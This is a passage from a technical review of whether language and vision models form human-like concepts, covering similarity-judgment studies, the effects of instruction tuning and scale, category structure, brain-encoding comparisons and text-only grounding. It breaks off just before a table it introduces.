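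The researchers tested what drove individual choices by removing one dimension at a time and measuring how much the probability of each choice changed. Meaning dominated people's choices even more than it dominated their dimensions. For VGG-16, visual and mixed dimensions mattered more. In a sizable share of triplets, people and the network made the same choice based on different dimensions. These matches count as successes in odd-one-out accuracy, so that measure can overstate how similar the underlying concepts are.

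Mahner and colleagues checked two other explanations. The first was that the raters were inclined to see meaning in some dimensions and not in others. But vectors learned only from text predicted the "meaning" dimensions much better than the "visual" ones, which supports the ratings. The second was that people relied on meaning because the instructions told them to focus on the object. But a new group told to consider the whole image agreed with the first group about as well as members of the first group agreed with each other.

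The study may still make networks look more visual than they are. According to *Representation Biases*, a network can represent some features more strongly than others because they are simpler or more common in its training data, even if they matter no more to what the network does. Colour and texture could therefore dominate a network's vectors even if the vectors also contain much information about meaning. This would fit the large improvements that linear probes produce on THINGS.

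A network that relies more on visual properties doesn't necessarily represent them as people do. *Do Vision Encoders Exhibit Human-like Color Thresholds?* (2026) compared how far a colour has to change before people and models can tell the difference. It scored each model by how much its thresholds overlapped with human ones, with 1 being a perfect match. Self-supervised models generally did best, unlike on THINGS. Models trained with language ranked both highest and lowest, and the best of them, AIM-v2, scored only about 0.22.

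## Do larger language models judge similarity more as people do?

Larger language models match people's similarity judgments better on average than smaller ones do, at least when researchers question the models in words. Among image models, by contrast, parameter count hardly mattered. But larger language models also tend to be newer and to have had more training of several kinds, and little of their advantage seems to come from parameter count itself.

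### Asking 77 models the same questions

The most detailed evidence comes from Studdiford and colleagues. They asked 77 openly available models which of two objects is more similar to a third, built a map of 128 THINGS concepts from each model's answers, and used Procrustes R² to compare these maps with the human map. The human map comes from people who looked at photographs, while the models saw only words. The colours and shapes in the photographs influenced people's choices, so even a model with perfectly human-like concepts might score below 1. The highest score was 0.492, for a version of Qwen 2.5 with 14 billion parameters.

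Studdiford and colleagues first examined one property of the models at a time:

| Property | Correlation with R² |
|---|---|
| Embedding width | 0.54 |
| Attention heads per layer | 0.52 |
| Parameter count | 0.45 |
| Number of layers | 0.41 |
| MLP width | 0.40 |
| Context length | 0.35 |
| Training tokens | 0.33 |
| Vocabulary size | 0.10 (not significant) |

Embedding width is how many numbers are in the vector that passes from one layer to the next. Attention heads let the vector for one word take in information from other words, and the MLP in each layer then processes each vector separately. Context length is how much text a model can take in at once.

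Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, also went with much higher scores. To compare all these properties, the researchers fitted a single regression of the form

R² = family + β₁ × (instruction-tuned) + β₂ × (width) + β₃ × (parameters) + … + error.

Each β estimates how much R² changes with one property when the others stay the same. The "family" term allows for differences between series such as Llama and Qwen. The regression explained 78% of the variance in the scores.

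Instruction tuning was the strongest predictor, with a β of 0.13. MLP width (0.049), embedding width (0.048) and context length (0.042) also had significant positive effects. Parameter count and the number of training tokens did not. Having more attention heads now predicted slightly lower scores, and so did training on images as well as text. The questions were only a few words long, so context length probably matters because it reflects a more recent training method.

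The main results also held for 213 emotion words, such as "dread" and "love". Instruction tuning had an even larger effect for these words (β = 0.235).

### Why parameter count matters only on its own

A correlation of 0.45 and a null result in the regression are compatible, because a large model usually differs from a small one in several ways at once. Some of the individual scores show how this works:

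| Model | Parameters | Before instruction tuning | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million | 0.092 | 0.085 |
| Gemma 3 | 4 billion | 0.147 | 0.438 |
| Gemma 3 | 12 billion | 0.127 | 0.431 |
| Gemma 3 | 27 billion | 0.143 | 0.460 |
| Gemma 2 | 2 billion | 0.126 | 0.321 |
| Gemma 2 | 9 billion | 0.178 | 0.440 |
| Gemma 2 | 27 billion | 0.369 | 0.433 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 billion | 0.104 | 0.459 |
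| Qwen 2.5 | 14 billion | 0.363 | 0.492 |

The effect of tuning can look like an effect of size. If a study compared only the untuned 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 with the tuned 27-billion-parameter one, the score would rise from 0.147 to 0.460, but the table shows that almost all of this difference comes from tuning. The same thing happens to a lesser degree in a larger collection of models whenever the bigger ones are more often tuned, or tuned better.

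Width causes a different problem, because the parameter count of a standard language model grows roughly with the number of layers times the square of the width. Once a regression includes width and the number of layers, adding parameter count can explain little more. The result shows only that models with more parameters did not score reliably higher than others with similar width, depth and training, so size may still matter. Studdiford and colleagues checked that their significant predictors did not overlap too much, but this check left out parameter count, which was not significant.

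The table also suggests that size matters up to a point. Instruction tuning did not improve the smallest Gemma 3's score, and it helped the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 less than the 9-billion one. All the tuned models in the table with about 4 billion parameters or more score between 0.43 and 0.49. Before tuning, the scores are erratic. Two of the larger models do fairly well, but the largest Gemma 3 does no better than a model a seventh of its size.

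Scores near 0.1 may mean very little. The comparison uses whichever rotation of a model's map best fits people's, so even a map made from random answers would usually score above zero. A low score could mean that a model's concepts are unlike people's, or that the model didn't follow the instruction to choose between two objects.

A few developers have published their models at several stages of instruction tuning. OLMo 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters, scored 0.299 before any tuning and 0.392 after learning to imitate example answers. Its score rose to 0.406 after training on pairs of better and worse answers, and to 0.414 after training with rewards for answers that a computer can check. Most of the gain came at the first stage. The 7-billion-parameter version also improved over the first two stages, from 0.179 to 0.347 and then 0.357, but the last stage lowered its score to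 0.241.

### Do more capable models do better?

Benchmark performance predicts these scores much better than ImageNet accuracy predicted human alignment in image models. The correlation with R² was 0.74 for BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and 0.71 for MMLU. It was 0.68 for IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, and only 0.36 for MUSR, which requires reasoning through long stories.

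Part of this link could arise because a model has to follow instructions both to do well on benchmarks and to answer the similarity questions. The published correlations allow a rough check. If a and b are the correlations of R² with BIG-Bench Hard and IFEval, and c is the correlation between the two benchmarks (0.44), the correlation with BIG-Bench Hard after allowing for IFEval is

(a − bc) / √[(1 − b²)(1 − c²)] = (0.74 − 0.30) / 0.66 = 0.67.

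So the ability to follow instructions, at least as IFEval measures it, explains little of the link with BIG-Bench Hard.

But the link does not extend to the most capable model in the study. GPT-5.4 has a reported score of 90.9 on BIG-Bench Hard, yet several open models with much lower benchmark scores matched people's judgments better. GPT-5.4 can follow the question, so its weaker match with people probably reflects how it judges similarity. It also did badly in Athreya and Malladi's test, which gave it the THINGS photographs.

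FastText, an older method far smaller than any of the 77 models, did surprisingly well for its size. It gives each word one fixed vector, based on the words that tend to appear near it. The comparison favours FastText in one respect, because Studdiford and colleagues used its vectors directly. Misinterpreted questions therefore could not lower its score.

### Reading a model's vectors instead of asking it

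*Cat, Rat, Meow* tested this difference by using both methods on the same word triplets. The study covered 32 language models from six families, most with between 270 million and 9 billion parameters. The human data came from 1,322 people who judged which of two words was closer in meaning to a third. At least 17 people judged each triplet, and the researchers used the majority choice for 2,539 triplets.

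To measure how similar a model finds two words, the researchers gave it each word separately and recorded the word's vectors at every layer. They took the model's choice to be the option whose vector had the higher cosine similarity to the third word's vector, and reported results for the layer that agreed best with people. They also asked the instruction-tuned models the question in a prompt, averaging over three random orders of the two options. Random guessing would match the majority's choice 50% of the time, and the average person matches it 82% of the time.

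| Model | Parameters | Vectors before tuning | Vectors after tuning | Answers after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5 billion | 66% | 80% | 44% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 1.5 billion | 67% | 78% | 57% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3 billion | 67% | 79% | 70% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 billion | 66% | 79% | 79% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 78% | 80% | 48% |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 80% | 81% | 69% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 81% | 82% | 82% |
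| Gemma 2 | 2 billion | 77% | 79% | 70% |
| Gemma 2 | 9 billion | 77% | 82% | 83% |

The vectors agreed with people about equally well at every size. The best result before tuning was 82%, for an OpenELM model with only 450 million parameters. The answers were very different. The smallest Qwen and Llama models answered no better than someone flipping a coin, although their vectors agreed with people on 80% of the triplets. Unusable answers don't explain this, because only 4% of the small Qwen's answers and 1% of the small Llama's were invalid. (They do explain the result for the OpenELM models, which scored zero because none of their answers had the right form.)

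To answer correctly, a model has to represent the three words sensibly, identify which two are the options, compare each with the third word, and name the closer one. A small model may be unable to do the later steps even if its vectors contain the right similarities. By this account, scale improves how a model uses its concepts much more than it changes the concepts themselves.

### Does scale improve the concepts or only their use?

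Among the tuned models in the study by Studdiford and colleagues, scores rise with size for the smallest models and then level off. This fits the account that size matters mainly until a model can answer the question properly.

Training models directly on human choices gives a similar result. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) used about 80,000 human similarity choices to train models that take both text and images. Larger models did better before this training, but afterwards size made little difference. The models with 4, 8 and 30 billion parameters then agreed with people on 56.8%, 57.0% and 56.2% of choices. The paper attributes the larger models' early advantage to more human-like concepts acquired during pretraining, but they may also have been better at the task. The training covered only about 2% of the available choices and taught the models a single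 reason for each one, so differences between sizes might reappear with richer training.

The word triplets may be too easy to reveal differences between models' vectors. In one triplet, people chose whether "watermill" or "fingerlike" was closer to "waterwheel". A small model can get many such triplets right without making fine distinctions, and a score of 82% leaves no room to improve on the average person. As a finer measure, the researchers checked whether a model's vectors made the two options almost equally close to the third word on triplets where people disagreed. The correlation was below 0.4, and larger models did no better. So at every model size, the vectors contained the majority's choice but little information about how clear that choice was.

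The vectors also differ from people's concepts in ways that accuracy does not show. Most people say that "meow" is closer to "cat" than "rat" is, but before instruction tuning, "rat" was closer in every model. People seem to have relied on association here, while the models' vectors grouped things of the same type.

Another difficulty is that a model does not have one fixed set of vectors. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3 70B a series of descriptions paired with the words they describe, followed by a description on its own. They recorded the vector from which the model would predict the missing word. A description avoids the ambiguity of a word like "bat", and the examples show the model what to do. With 48 or more examples, these vectors predicted 52.4% of people's choices on THINGS triplets,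 compared with 43.5% for FastText. With fewer examples, they predicted fewer of the choices.

A large model's vectors can therefore be clearly more human-like than FastText's, even though FastText did well on the 128 concepts. But much of the difference may come from words with more than one meaning. DeConf, which also uses fixed vectors but has a separate one for each meaning of a word, reached 49.7%. Xu and colleagues also tested 66 other models and found that larger ones were generally better at finding the right word for a description. This shows that larger models infer concepts more accurately, but not that they arrange those concepts more as people do.

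Instruction tuning may also change a model's concepts, not just how well the model uses them. In several families, the vectors of tuned models agreed with people more than those of untuned models did. Tuning raised the agreement of Qwen's vectors with people from about 66% to 79%, and that of Minitron-4B, another small model, from 59% to 78%. In Llama it changed almost nothing. Some of the improvement may come from how the researchers presented the words, since they gave tuned models each word as a user's message and untuned models the word alone.

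A model's answers can agree with people more often than its vectors do. *Cat, Rat, Meow* also tested a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained to reason in writing before answering. Its vectors agreed with people on 71% of the triplets and its answers on 80%. The model may be able to work out similarities that its vectors for single words don't directly show. Its original training focused on mathematics, which could also have made those vectors less human-like.

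Once a model can do the task, its answers reflect its vectors to some extent, but how much depends on the kind of question. *From Associations to Activations* (2026) compared answers with vectors in eight instruction-tuned models, using 5,000 nouns and more than 17.5 million trials. When the models chose the most similar words, their answers matched the similarities among their vectors much better than when they gave free word associations.

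For models with up to about 9 billion parameters, there is good evidence that size improves answers more than it improves the underlying similarities. It is unknown whether this is also true of the leading models, because their developers don't publish the vectors.

### Small models with human-like categories

Categories provide another test of a model's vectors. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) tested more than 40 language models, with 300 million to 72 billion parameters, using three classic psychology experiments from the 1970s. In those experiments, people judged how well items fit categories such as furniture, birds and clothing. The three experiments cover 1,049 items in 34 categories.

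For each model, they sorted the items' vectors into as many groups as there were human categories, placing items with nearby vectors together. They scored the result with adjusted mutual information:

AMI = (shared information − shared information expected by chance) / (maximum − shared information expected by chance).

"Shared information" measures how much knowing an item's group helps predict its human category. A score of 1 means the two groupings are identical, and 0 means they agree no more than random groupings would.

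At their best layers, the models averaged about 0.55. BERT-large, a 2018 model with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60, matching or exceeding models 100 times its size. Word2Vec and GloVe, which, like FastText, use fixed vectors, came close to the modern models. Across all the models, the amount of computation per word had no systematic relation to the score.

BERT is trained to fill in missing words using the text on both sides, whereas most current language models, such as Llama, predict the next word from the preceding text. Shani and colleagues compared a few model families trained on matched data and found that BERT-like models still did better. The training objective and architecture may therefore matter more than size, although almost all the large models in the study were next-word predictors.

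When the researchers translated the items into Spanish, German, Italian and Russian, however, larger models had clearly more human-like categories in all four languages. Shani and colleagues suggest that small models learned too little from the limited text in these languages. If so, size helps only when small models haven't seen enough relevant data.

More training text also has diminishing returns. Shani and colleagues followed OLMo-7B through 57 stages of training, from about 4 billion to 2.5 trillion tokens. Its score rose from near zero to about 0.45, reaching 80% of its final level in the first 10% of training.

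The models were much worse at judging which members of a category are typical. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin. The researchers measured how close each item's vector was to the vector for its category name, then correlated this with people's ratings. Using the vectors from each model's input layer, the correlations in the three experiments were:

| Model | Rosch, 1973 | Rosch, 1975 | McCloskey and Glucksberg, 1978 |
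|---|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| BERT-large | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The larger Llama does slightly better on typicality than the smaller one, but both are far behind Word2Vec. The input layer alone is not a fair test of all a large model's knowledge, since most of the processing happens in later layers, but the layers that grouped items best usually did even worse on typicality. By this measure, a model can apparently group robins and penguins together as birds without placing robins closer to "bird" than penguins.

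Shani and colleagues also argue that language models compress concepts more efficiently than people do. They measure efficiency as

L = complexity + β × distortion,

where complexity is the amount of information needed to say which group an item belongs to, distortion is how spread out the vectors in each group are, and a lower L is better. Groups made from the models' vectors always had a lower L than human categories. But the procedure that makes these groups looks for the ones with the least spread, so it would be surprising if categories that people chose for other reasons did as well. The result is weak evidence about how people and models form concepts.

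### Changing what a language model learns to predict

The clearest evidence that the training objective matters comes from Zhang, Jurafsky and Shani (2026), in *Learning Concepts, Not Tokens*. Ordinary training rewards a language model only for predicting the exact next word. In "this sticker can be placed here", the word "put" counts as an error even though it means nearly the same. Zhang and colleagues grouped such words into a set T* and gave the model credit for all of them:

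L = −log [sum of the probabilities of the words in T*].

Suppose a model gives "placed" a probability of 0.2, and "put", "attached" and "positioned" a total of 0.3. The ordinary loss is −log 0.2, or 1.61. The new loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69, so it penalizes the model much less for spreading its predictions over words with similar meanings.

They briefly trained nine existing models further with this loss, three sizes each of Llama, Qwen and Falcon. In all nine, the similarities between sentences moved closer to people's ratings. The same amount of ordinary training, or training with random sets of words in place of synonyms, led to less improvement. This suggests the improvement came from the relations between meanings and not just from additional training or a more forgiving loss.

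Larger models generally agreed slightly less with people than smaller ones did. Zhang and colleagues see this as consistent with the earlier work by Shani and colleagues, which found no effect of size. But they also suggest that the lower agreement could come from taking all vectors from the last layer, since larger models may represent meaning more strongly in the middle layers. This is plausible, because agreement with people usually peaked before the last layer in *Cat, Rat, Meow*. The result is therefore better evidence about the effect of the objective than about whether greater size lowers agreement.

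### Some kinds of meaning improve with size and others don't

Larger models may judge some concepts more as people do, but not others. *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026) found that larger models rated words more as people do on most aspects of meaning, but not on emotion or on whether something is alive. The researchers suggest that text contains more information about properties such as time and appearance than about feelings and intentions.

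Abstract concepts show a similar limit. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) studied how 21 models describe such concepts and found that, even in their written answers, larger or generally stronger models did not reliably match people better. All the models agreed with people far less than people agree with each other. In one experiment, three models listed properties of abstract words. They mentioned more verbal associations than people did and fewer emotions and inner states.

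Models do not always do poorly on emotion words, though. On the 213 emotion words that Studdiford and colleagues tested, embedding width had a correlation of 0.56 with how human-like a model was. A model could learn from text that dread is closer to fear than to love, and still differ from people in how strongly it connects other words with feelings.

Results for figurative language are also mixed. In *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models*, Bollepally, Yamauchi and colleagues (2026) collected ratings from 211 students on six kinds of sentences, including sarcasm, idioms and Gen Z slang. Each sentence had 40 rating questions, such as how sarcastic or sentimental it was. The researchers treated the 40 ratings as a vector and used RSA to compare people with three Google models: Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters), Gemma 3 (27 billion) and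 Gemma 4 (31 billion).

These vectors consist of the models' answers, not their internal activity, despite the paper's title. From Gemma 3 to Gemma 4, the correlation with people rose from 0.59 to 0.71 for sarcastic sentences and from 0.43 to 0.69 for slang, but across the three models it fell from 0.70 to 0.31 for emotional sentences. Bollepally and colleagues conclude that model size had no consistent effect. The study used only 20 ordinary sentences of each kind and three models from different generations, so it can't show whether size caused any of these changes. Gemma 4 is only slightly larger than Gemma 3, so its gains on sarcasm and slang more likely come from newer data or training methods.

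## Do larger language models match the brain's encoding of meaning better?

A small language model can fail a similarity question for reasons that have little to do with its concepts. Comparing models with brain recordings avoids this problem because neither the person nor the model has to answer questions. A person listens to a story in a scanner, and a model processes the same text. Most of these studies find that larger models match brain activity better. But larger models also have longer vectors, which make a good match easier to get, and researchers disagree about how much of the improvement remains after accounting for this.

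### Fitting a model to brain activity

Antonello, Vaidya and Huth (2023), in *Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI*, used functional MRI recordings of three people who had each listened to about 20 hours of podcast stories. They gave a transcript of the stories to a language model and took the vector for each word from one of its layers. The scanner measures blood flow, which responds to brain activity with a delay of several seconds, so they predicted the activity at time t from the vectors 2, 4, 6 and 8 seconds earlier:

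ŷ(t) = w₁·x(t−2) + w₂·x(t−4) + w₃·x(t−6) + w₄·x(t−8).

Here x(t) is the model's vector for the words heard at time t, and ŷ(t) is the predicted activity in one voxel, a cube of brain tissue 2.6 millimetres wide. Each w is a list of weights, one for every number in the vector. For each voxel and layer, a computer finds the weights that best reproduce the recorded activity, with a penalty on large weights. The fitted weights then predict activity for stories not used in the fitting, and the score is the correlation between predicted and recorded activity.

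This is now the standard method. López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, reviewed 25 recent MRI studies, 22 of which used it. As with a linear probe, a high score shows that the vectors contain the relevant information, but not that the model organises it as the brain does.

### Evidence that larger models fit better

Antonello and colleagues tested six sizes of OPT, a family of language models from Meta. The version with 30 billion parameters had correlations about 15% higher than the one with 125 million. Beyond 30 billion, the correlations stopped improving.

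They suspect that this plateau came from a shortage of brain data. The 30-billion-parameter model has 7,168 numbers in each vector, so with four delays the regression has to fit 28,672 weights per voxel. The next larger model requires 36,864, more than the roughly 33,000 time points in the recordings. Using ten times as many stories raised the smallest model's score by 122%, while using ten times as many parameters raised scores by only about 4.4%.

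*fMRI predictors based on language models of increasing complexity* (Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier, 2024) tested how well 28 language models predicted the average brain activity of 49 people listening to *The Little Prince*. The models came from eight families and had 124 million to 14.2 billion parameters. Larger models generally predicted the activity better, with a correlation of 0.95 between a model's score and the logarithm of its parameter count.

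The larger models also fitted the left side of the brain better than the right, while the smallest fitted both sides about equally well. In most people, damage to the left side is what disrupts language, so this pattern suggests that the larger models capture something specific to language. A general statistical advantage would probably improve the fit on both sides.

*Increasing alignment of large language models with language processing* (Gao, Ma and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend in reading. It compared models with 50 people who read science articles in a scanner, one sentence at a time. The comparison used the models' attention weights rather than their word vectors. Attention weights determine how much a model draws on each earlier word when it processes a new one. The match with brain activity improved from GPT-2, with up to 1.5 billion parameters, to the largest LLaMA model,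 with 65 billion. Larger models were also better at predicting which earlier words readers looked back at.

Instruction tuning did not change either result, although it was the strongest predictor of human-like similarity judgments in the study by Studdiford and colleagues. This fits the idea that tuning mainly helps a model answer questions. But López-Cardona and colleagues describe two studies in which tuning improved the fit to the brain, by an average of 6% in one of them, so the effect may depend on the models and on what researchers extract from them.

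### The problem of wider vectors

The extra numbers in a larger model's vectors give the regression more predictors, and some of these will help even if the model has learned nothing about language. Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier saw a hint of this when they gave each word a fixed vector of random numbers. Vectors with 1,024 numbers predicted brain activity better than vectors with 300.

*Vectors from Larger Language Models Predict Human Reading Time and fMRI Data* (Lin, Zhu and Schuler, 2025) compared trained models with untrained copies of the same width. An untrained model has random weights and has not learned anything about meaning, but it still gives different words different vectors, and each word's vector also depends on the words before it. A regression can use these differences to recover simple facts, such as a word's position in a sentence. Reservoir computing uses the same effect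 by leaving a large random network unchanged and training only a simple layer that reads from it.

The quantity of interest is the gain from training,

G = r_trained − r_untrained,

where each r is the correlation between predictions and human data. Suppose a small model scores 0.10 before training and 0.20 after it, and a large model scores 0.20 before and 0.24 after. The large model fits better, but its gain from training is only 0.04, compared with 0.10 for the small one. A researcher who looked only at trained models would conclude that larger models had learned more brain-like representations.

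Lin and colleagues used two sets of MRI recordings and three sets of reading times. They first tested 25 trained models and found that larger models fit three of the five datasets better. They then tested Pythia, a family of models whose developers also published the untrained versions. They took vectors of between 512 and 5,120 numbers from four depths in each Pythia model.

On four of the five datasets, larger untrained models predicted the human data better than smaller ones at every depth. Training improved the scores, but generally by less in larger models. The gain shrank significantly with size in 14 of 20 combinations of dataset and depth. On three datasets, including both sets of MRI recordings, the gain fell to about zero once models had a few billion parameters. The pattern remained when the researchers penalised large weights. Where they could estimate a noise ceiling, nearly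 all scores were below it, so the larger models had room to improve.

The same objection may apply to part of the study by Gao and colleagues. Their eye-movement analysis used one predictor per attention head, and the number of heads rose from 12 in the smallest GPT-2 to 64 in the largest LLaMA. Their result on instruction tuning doesn't have this problem, because a tuned model has as many heads as its untuned version.

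### How much of the size effect is left?

Lin and colleagues' results don't establish their suggestion that larger models may be less like human sentence processing, or that large untrained networks might even model it as well as trained ones. Two models can have the same correlation with brain activity for different reasons. For example, an untrained model might predict the activity from a sentence's position, and a trained one from its meaning. Putting both models' vectors into one regression could reveal such a difference, but subtracting one correlation from the other can't.

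The datasets also limit what the result shows about meaning. Reading times partly reflect how long or unexpected a word is. One of the MRI datasets had only about 200 to 300 sentences per person for fitting the regression, fewer than the 512 numbers in the narrowest model's vectors, so its scores are a weak basis for comparing models, with or without a penalty.

Both sets of MRI recordings also come only from the language network, a group of regions in the frontal and temporal lobes that respond selectively to language. Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier found the strongest effects of model size in the left angular gyrus, the medial prefrontal cortex and the precuneus, which are mostly outside that network. They found smaller effects in the middle temporal and inferior frontal gyri, which are closer to the network's core. So Lin and colleagues may have studied the regions where model size has the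 least effect.

*From Language to Cognition* (2025) suggests why size might matter little in the brain's language network. It concludes that the network resembles models more in the formal aspects of language, such as grammar, than in the functional ones, such as using language to reason. If small models already handle grammar well, larger ones would match the network little better. The study avoided the width problem by selecting the same number of units from every model and, according to Lin and colleagues, found that the fit neither rose nor fell with size.

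Hong, Wang and colleagues (2024) reply most directly to the width objection in *Scale matters*, particularly in the revised version from August 2026. They recorded activity from electrodes placed on the brains of epilepsy patients as they listened to a 30-minute podcast. The models had between 82 million and 70 billion parameters. One family, GPT-Neo, had four sizes trained on the same text, so differences in training data can't explain differences in their results. The larger versions predicted brain activity better than the smallest at about a third of the 160 electrodes. Across all families, the fit stopped improving at around 7 billion parameters.

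Hong and colleagues equalised the widths using principal component analysis, which replaces each vector with a shorter one that keeps the directions of greatest variation. Larger models still fitted better, although all the scores were considerably lower. A reviewer of *Scale matters* noted that the drop looked bigger for larger models, as one would expect if they had benefited more from their width. The reviewer later said the response had addressed these concerns.

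So the number of predictors doesn't seem to explain the whole trend. But training may not explain the rest, because a large untrained network might also beat a small one when their vectors are shortened in the same way. Hong and colleagues compared trained and untrained versions of only the smallest GPT-Neo model, where training clearly helped. Neither they nor Lin and colleagues report comparing large trained and untrained models with vectors shortened this way.

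Other evidence suggests that what a model has learned does matter. Among the ten models with more than 3 billion parameters that Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier tested, parameter count no longer significantly predicted the fit (r = 0.30), but performance did. The fit correlated at 0.83 with scores on HellaSwag, a benchmark in which a model chooses the most plausible continuation of a text, and at −0.86 with perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts words better. Width can't easily explain this, since a well-trained model such as Mistral 7B outperforms OPT-13B on language tasks despite being about half its size. Ten models from different families are a small sample, but the result agrees with the findings on language models' similarity judgments, where benchmark scores predicted human-likeness better than parameter count did.

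These studies suggest that greater capability modestly improves a model's fit to brain activity, and that size itself has a smaller and less certain effect. Size appears to matter most when researchers compare trained models without controlling for width.

### Which kinds of meaning become more human-like

A single score can't show which aspects of meaning a model shares with people. *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026) examined ten aspects separately. It avoided the width problem by having every model rate each word on the same ten aspects.

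One person retold eight stories in Mandarin while an MEG scanner recorded their brain activity. Twenty-two listeners then heard recordings of the stories in the same kind of scanner. Another 20 people rated 766 nouns and verbs from the stories on ten properties: perception, movement, space, time, social content, animacy (whether the word relates to living things), emotion, attention, causality and drive (whether it relates to goals or needs). GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 rated the same words with the same instructions.

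The researchers first used the ratings to predict the speaker's brain activity, then used that predicted activity to predict the listeners' activity. This isolates the part of their shared activity that is related to a given property. To exclude the effects of sound, they calculated

unique contribution = R² with sound and meaning − R² with sound alone,

where R² is the share of variance in the listeners' activity that the regression explains.

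With all ten properties together, every model's ratings predicted the shared activity about as well as human ratings did, and GPT-3.5 did not differ significantly from GPT-4.1. The models did differ in how each property related to activity in different pairs of brain regions, and the three GPT-4 models were closer to the human pattern than GPT-3.5 was. Two models can therefore predict brain activity equally well overall even if one organises meaning less like people do.

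To see how much a model's ratings added to human ones, the researchers divided the R² for human ratings alone by the R² for human and model ratings together. A value of 1 means that the model's ratings explain nothing beyond what the human ratings already explain. The trends with model size differed between properties, and between the ratings and the brain data:

| Property | Did ratings become more human-like with size? | Did overlap in brain data increase with size? |
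|---|---|---|
| Emotion | No | No |
| Animacy | No | Yes |
| Causality | Yes | No |
| The other seven, including time, perception and social content | Yes | Yes |

Emotion is the only property that improved on neither measure, and it also had the lowest overlap. Animacy improved on one measure but remained furthest from the human pattern when the researchers compared how the properties were arranged. They also count social meaning among the main differences between models and people. Larger models did improve on it, but a gap remains.

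The researchers' explanation is that text contains too little information about feelings and intentions. This is plausible, but the study doesn't test it, because all five models also differ in their training data and later tuning.

"Size" also only loosely describes how the models differed. OpenAI hasn't published the parameter counts of these GPT models, so the researchers ranked the five models using outside estimates and treated the rank as a rough guide to capability. Much of the trend comes from GPT-3.5, which was the least human-like on several measures. DeepSeek-V3, ranked second smallest, overlapped with people about as much as GPT-4.1, ranked largest. The statistical tests count each listener's result for each model as a separate observation, which makes the trends look more certain than a comparison of only five models allows. All the brain data also depend on a single speaker.

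### What brain recordings add to similarity judgments

Brain recordings show how people process meaning while they follow a story, which isolated choices can't show. They also show where in the brain a model fits well, and which of its layers fit best. Hong and colleagues found that the best-fitting layer comes relatively earlier in larger models. For most electrodes, the best-fitting layer of the largest GPT-Neo model was in the first quarter of its layers. They suggest that early layers build up general information about meaning, while later ones specialise in predicting the next word. This would support Zhang and colleagues' suggestion that last-layer vectors understate how human-like larger models are.

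But brain recordings also reflect activity unrelated to meaning. In one of the datasets that Lin and colleagues used, a sentence's length and position in the passage alone predicted activity with a correlation of 0.149, about as well as vectors from several of the smallest untrained models. Similarity judgments have less of this problem because people report directly which things they consider alike. A model that predicts activity in the language network well might still place a cat closer to a candelabra than to a dog, and its brain score alone would not show this.

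## Can text alone produce human-like concepts, or must a model also see?

People learn what a flower is by looking at flowers, smelling them and picking them. A text-only language model learns only from what people have written. If its concepts are still human-like, language must carry most of their structure. If they differ from people's mainly on things such as colour and movement, more text may not help much.

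### Two views of what concepts require

According to theories of grounded cognition, concepts depend on sensory and bodily experience, so someone who has never seen or smelled a flower doesn't fully know what one is. The opposite view is that language captures most of this knowledge, because the people who wrote the text had those experiences. This view fits with conceptual role semantics, the theory that a concept's meaning lies in its relations to other concepts and its role in thinking. A model could learn those relations from text without any sensory experience of the things the text describes.

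*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) describes a simulation that shows how much relations alone can reveal. A program was given one set of vectors for words, another for pictures, and the correct pairings for about 21 concepts. It then had to match two new words with two new pictures. It chose the pairing in which the new words' similarities to the known words best fit the new pictures' similarities to the known pictures. It was right about 80% of the time, and about 90% when given 83 known concepts. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

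The two views predict different results from training larger models on more text. If sensory experience is essential, larger models should get closer to people on properties that writers discuss at length but stay behind on colour, taste and movement. In that case, training on images should help, at least with how things look. If language is enough, those gaps should keep shrinking and images should add little. A third possibility is that text contains sensory information, but so little that a model needs enormous amounts of text to learn it.

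Some studies have found that people born blind have colour concepts similar to those of sighted people, while others have found marked differences in what the two groups know about colour.

### Rating words on the senses

*Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's ratings of 4,442 words with human ratings from two earlier surveys, of 829 and 3,500 people. The final version, *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (2025), added Google's PaLM 2 and Gemini 1.0 Pro.

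People and models answered 18 questions about each word. Seven were about general properties, such as how positive or exciting the word is. Six were about how much people experience the thing through sight, hearing, touch, taste, smell or sensations inside the body, and five were about actions with different parts of the body. The models got almost the same instructions as the people, but they kept replying that they had no body, so the researchers asked them how much "human beings" experience each thing.

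These are some of the rank correlations with people's average ratings:

| Property | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Valence (how good or bad) | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Arousal (how exciting) | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Concreteness | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| Imageability (how easy to imagine) | 0.26 | 0.91 |
| Experienced by sight | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| Actions with the foot or leg | 0.38 | 0.58 |

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both did well on emotion (valence and how much control a word makes people feel) and on salience (arousal, size and association with gender). Across all seven general properties, the median correlation was 0.64 for GPT-3.5 and 0.77 for GPT-4. For the senses and movement together, the medians were only 0.35 and 0.57.

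People also disagree with each other, so the researchers compared single runs of each model with single people. This table counts the properties on which they found no credible evidence that a model was less similar to a person than another person would be:

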